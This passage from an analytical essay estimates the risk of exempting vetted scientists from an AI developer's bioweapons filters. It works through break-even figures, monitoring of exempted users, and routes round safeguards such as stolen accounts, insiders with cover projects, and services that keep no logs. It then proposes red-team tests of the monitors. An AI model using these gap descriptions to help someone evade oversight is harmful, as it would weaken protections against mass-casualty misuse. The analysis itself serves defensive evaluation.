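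The figure of 1 in 10,000 is deliberately pessimistic. In the earlier vetting example, only about 1 approved user in 1.8 million was malicious, but that example covered only people who lied on their applications. It left out scientists who become malicious during the year, are coerced, or have their accounts stolen. An application form cannot detect any of these cases.

The next table shows how far the break-even point moves when the numbers for exempted users change. The public group stays at five undetected cases.

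| Yearly chance (p) | Share missed (m) | Undetected cases a year | How many times as harmful each case must be to match the public's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1.8 million | 20% | 0.002 | 2,250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 0.4 | 12.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 4 | 1.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 16 | 0.3 |

So the same formula can make exemptions look trivial or like the main source of danger, and the published evidence doesn't rule out much of this range.

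### Whether a case could be 12.5 times as harmful

H, like uplift, should count only what the model adds. A trained virologist with a laboratory is far more likely than a beginner to succeed at making a weapon, perhaps thousands of times more, but that difference does not by itself show that exempted users pass the 12.5 mark.

If the unfiltered answers raised a beginner's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, the increase would be 0.09 percentage points. Raising an expert's chance from 5% to 6% would be an increase of one point, about 11 times the beginner's and just below the break-even figure. If the expert's chance rose to 7% instead, the increase would be about 22 times the beginner's, and the exempted group would be the larger danger. The answer therefore depends on changes in an expert's chances that are too small for anyone to measure.

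The September cases give a little evidence that the effect on experts varies with the model. Anthropic judged that its weakest models gave the bird-flu researcher mainly clerical help. Its much stronger Opus 5 took about an hour to produce a hypothesis, an experimental design and a statistical plan for a grant application on relatives of smallpox. That probably saved a skilled applicant weeks of writing, though much work remains between a grant application and a laboratory result. Many exempted users want Mythos, which is stronger than Opus 5.

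The people who can do the most damage are probably also the best at hiding it, so a developer that multiplies the average chance of escaping notice by the average harm will probably underestimate the risk. Suppose one of the two bad users a year is clumsy, with a 5% chance of escaping notice and a harm of 1 unit, and the other is an expert, with a 35% chance and a harm of 19. The average chance is 20% and the average harm is 10, so the formula gives 2 × 0.2 × 10, or 4 units. The correct total is 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 19, or 6.7 units.

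Some of this risk would remain even if a developer refused all exemptions. The two malicious users in the example would then face the public filter, which would miss 5% of them, or 0.1 cases a year. The exemptions are therefore responsible for 0.3 of the 0.4 undetected cases, or slightly more if thieves would not have bothered with accounts that had no special access.

The number of users is also easy to undercount. An exemption for one university team may cover dozens of people, and an estimate that counts only approved scientists misses others who work without filters. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's contractor platforms with the weapons filters off, more than twice the 20,000 in the example.

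### What monitoring can do with a small group

The best reason to expect exemptions to be safe is that a developer can investigate a small group properly. In the example, two of the 20,000 exempted users are a problem each year. A monitoring system that catches 80% of problem users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 200 false alarms and 1.6 true ones a year. That is roughly four investigations a week, which a few biologists on the developer's staff could handle. The same system applied to 100 million public users would wrongly flag a million people.

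Exemptions also make it easier to monitor other users. Once vetted researchers move to their own programme, fewer of the remaining blocked requests come from legitimate scientists, so each one deserves slightly more suspicion. If exempted laboratories had sent half of the 10,000 wrongly blocked requests in the earlier example, moving them would cut the number of wrongly blocked requests for each correctly blocked one from about 1,050 to about 530, which is still far too many to investigate by hand.

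When an exemption covers only one project, the reviewer can compare each request with that project. If a group with permission to study a vaccine strain starts asking about an unrelated toxin, the mismatch is easy to notice. A patient attacker would get around this by choosing a legitimate project that includes the knowledge they want. The live-vaccine group in the earlier example would have had to ask about growing a dangerous virus anyway. A project limit is therefore good at catching an honest user who drifts from the project, or a thief who doesn't know what the laboratory works on, but much less good at catching an insider who planned ahead.

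Accountability deters people who expect to be caught and have something to lose. Anthropic states on a help page that its usage policy applies in full to every tier of its cyber programme, even where the company relaxes its filters. Such terms should deter an ambitious postdoc, but they will do little to deter a scientist whose government has ordered the work, and nothing to deter someone who has stolen a researcher's password.

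Monitoring can also catch misuse too late. In the bird-flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the grant application on smallpox relatives took an hour. A reviewer who reads such a conversation the next day cannot take the answer back. Late detection still helps, because turning an answer into a weapon would take weeks or months, and the developer could alert the authorities in that time. But m should count any case that the developer notices too late to prevent harm, so 20% may be optimistic.

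Reviewers also need logs of the conversations. The users of the mosquito-borne virus platform reached Claude partly through services with zero data retention, which kept no record of the conversations, and some still had access through those services after Anthropic banned the accounts it had found. Anthropic stores vetted life scientists' conversations with Mythos 5.2 for 30 days by default, but a project under a six-month grant can spread suspicious questions over a much longer period. Unless Anthropic keeps flagged conversations or a summary of earlier warnings for longer, a reviewer in the sixth month can't check the first month's activity.

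### What an argument for release should include

A developer that releases a model behind filters and then exempts some users has to justify both the release and the exemptions. Evidence about the filters can help justify only the release, because the filters no longer apply to exempt users.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its policy at the time required it to show that its replacement controls for trusted users gave "equivalent levels of assurance". Its safeguards report for the model listed abuse of an exemption among seven ways an attacker might get sustained help. For example, the company might approve an attacker by mistake, or an attacker might steal an approved customer's key. Anthropic judged such abuse unlikely because it vetted these users, monitored them, required them to keep their systems secure, and paid outside firms to look for leaked keys on black markets.

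Anthropic gave no figures for how often its monitoring of exempted users would catch misuse, though it gave numbers for other parts of the argument. It expected effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Its new filter blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had succeeded against an earlier version. Neither example covered an approved scientist who later turns malicious, which is what the FBI believes happened with the anthrax letters.

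Anthropic has since replaced that policy, but the standard is still worth having. It needs a clearer definition, because "equivalent" could refer to undetected cases per person or in total. With the invented numbers above, the average exempted user produces 400 times as many undetected cases as the average member of the public, but exempted users as a group produce less than a tenth as many as the public. A developer could truthfully claim equivalence in total while falling far short of it per person. The danger to the world depends on the total, but the per-person figure shows what would happen if the programme grew. At 250,000 exempted users, the example would have as many undetected cases in the programme as outside it.

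A developer making an honest argument for release would therefore include a separate estimate for exempted users. It would count everyone with reduced filters, including students, contractors and its own staff. It would treat attackers who gain approval, insiders who become malicious, coerced or unwitting scientists, and stolen accounts separately, because different controls stop each of them. Ranges would be more credible than single numbers. If the range were 2,250 to 0.3, as in the table above, the developer would have to admit that it doesn't know whether the programme is safe, and keep it small until it does.

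It would also contain evidence that monitoring works, which developers could get by testing it. A trusted biologist would hold a real grant, do ordinary research with the model for some months, and mix in a harmless imitation of a weapons project without the reviewers knowing. Other testers could play a thief who has taken over a laboratory's account, or a student whose supervisor knows nothing about the extra questions. The developer would record how many testers the reviewers caught, how long it took, and how many innocent laboratories they investigated.

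The number of tests needed is manageable. If monitoring missed 20% of cases, it would catch 14 in a row only about 4% of the time, so 14 catches without a miss would be decent evidence that the miss rate is below 20%. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 5%, the developer would need 59 catches without a miss. The testers should be at least as skilled as the people the developer worries about, since catching 59 careless impostors is little evidence that monitoring would catch a careful expert.

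An independent group should run at least some of these tests. Sceptics of the September report could not check its claims, and the cyber tier test came from Anthropic as well. The group could see the details under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the rates. If it found, for example, that monitoring caught insiders less often than thieves, the developer could keep filtering the few most dangerous questions, even for vetted users, until its reviewers improved.
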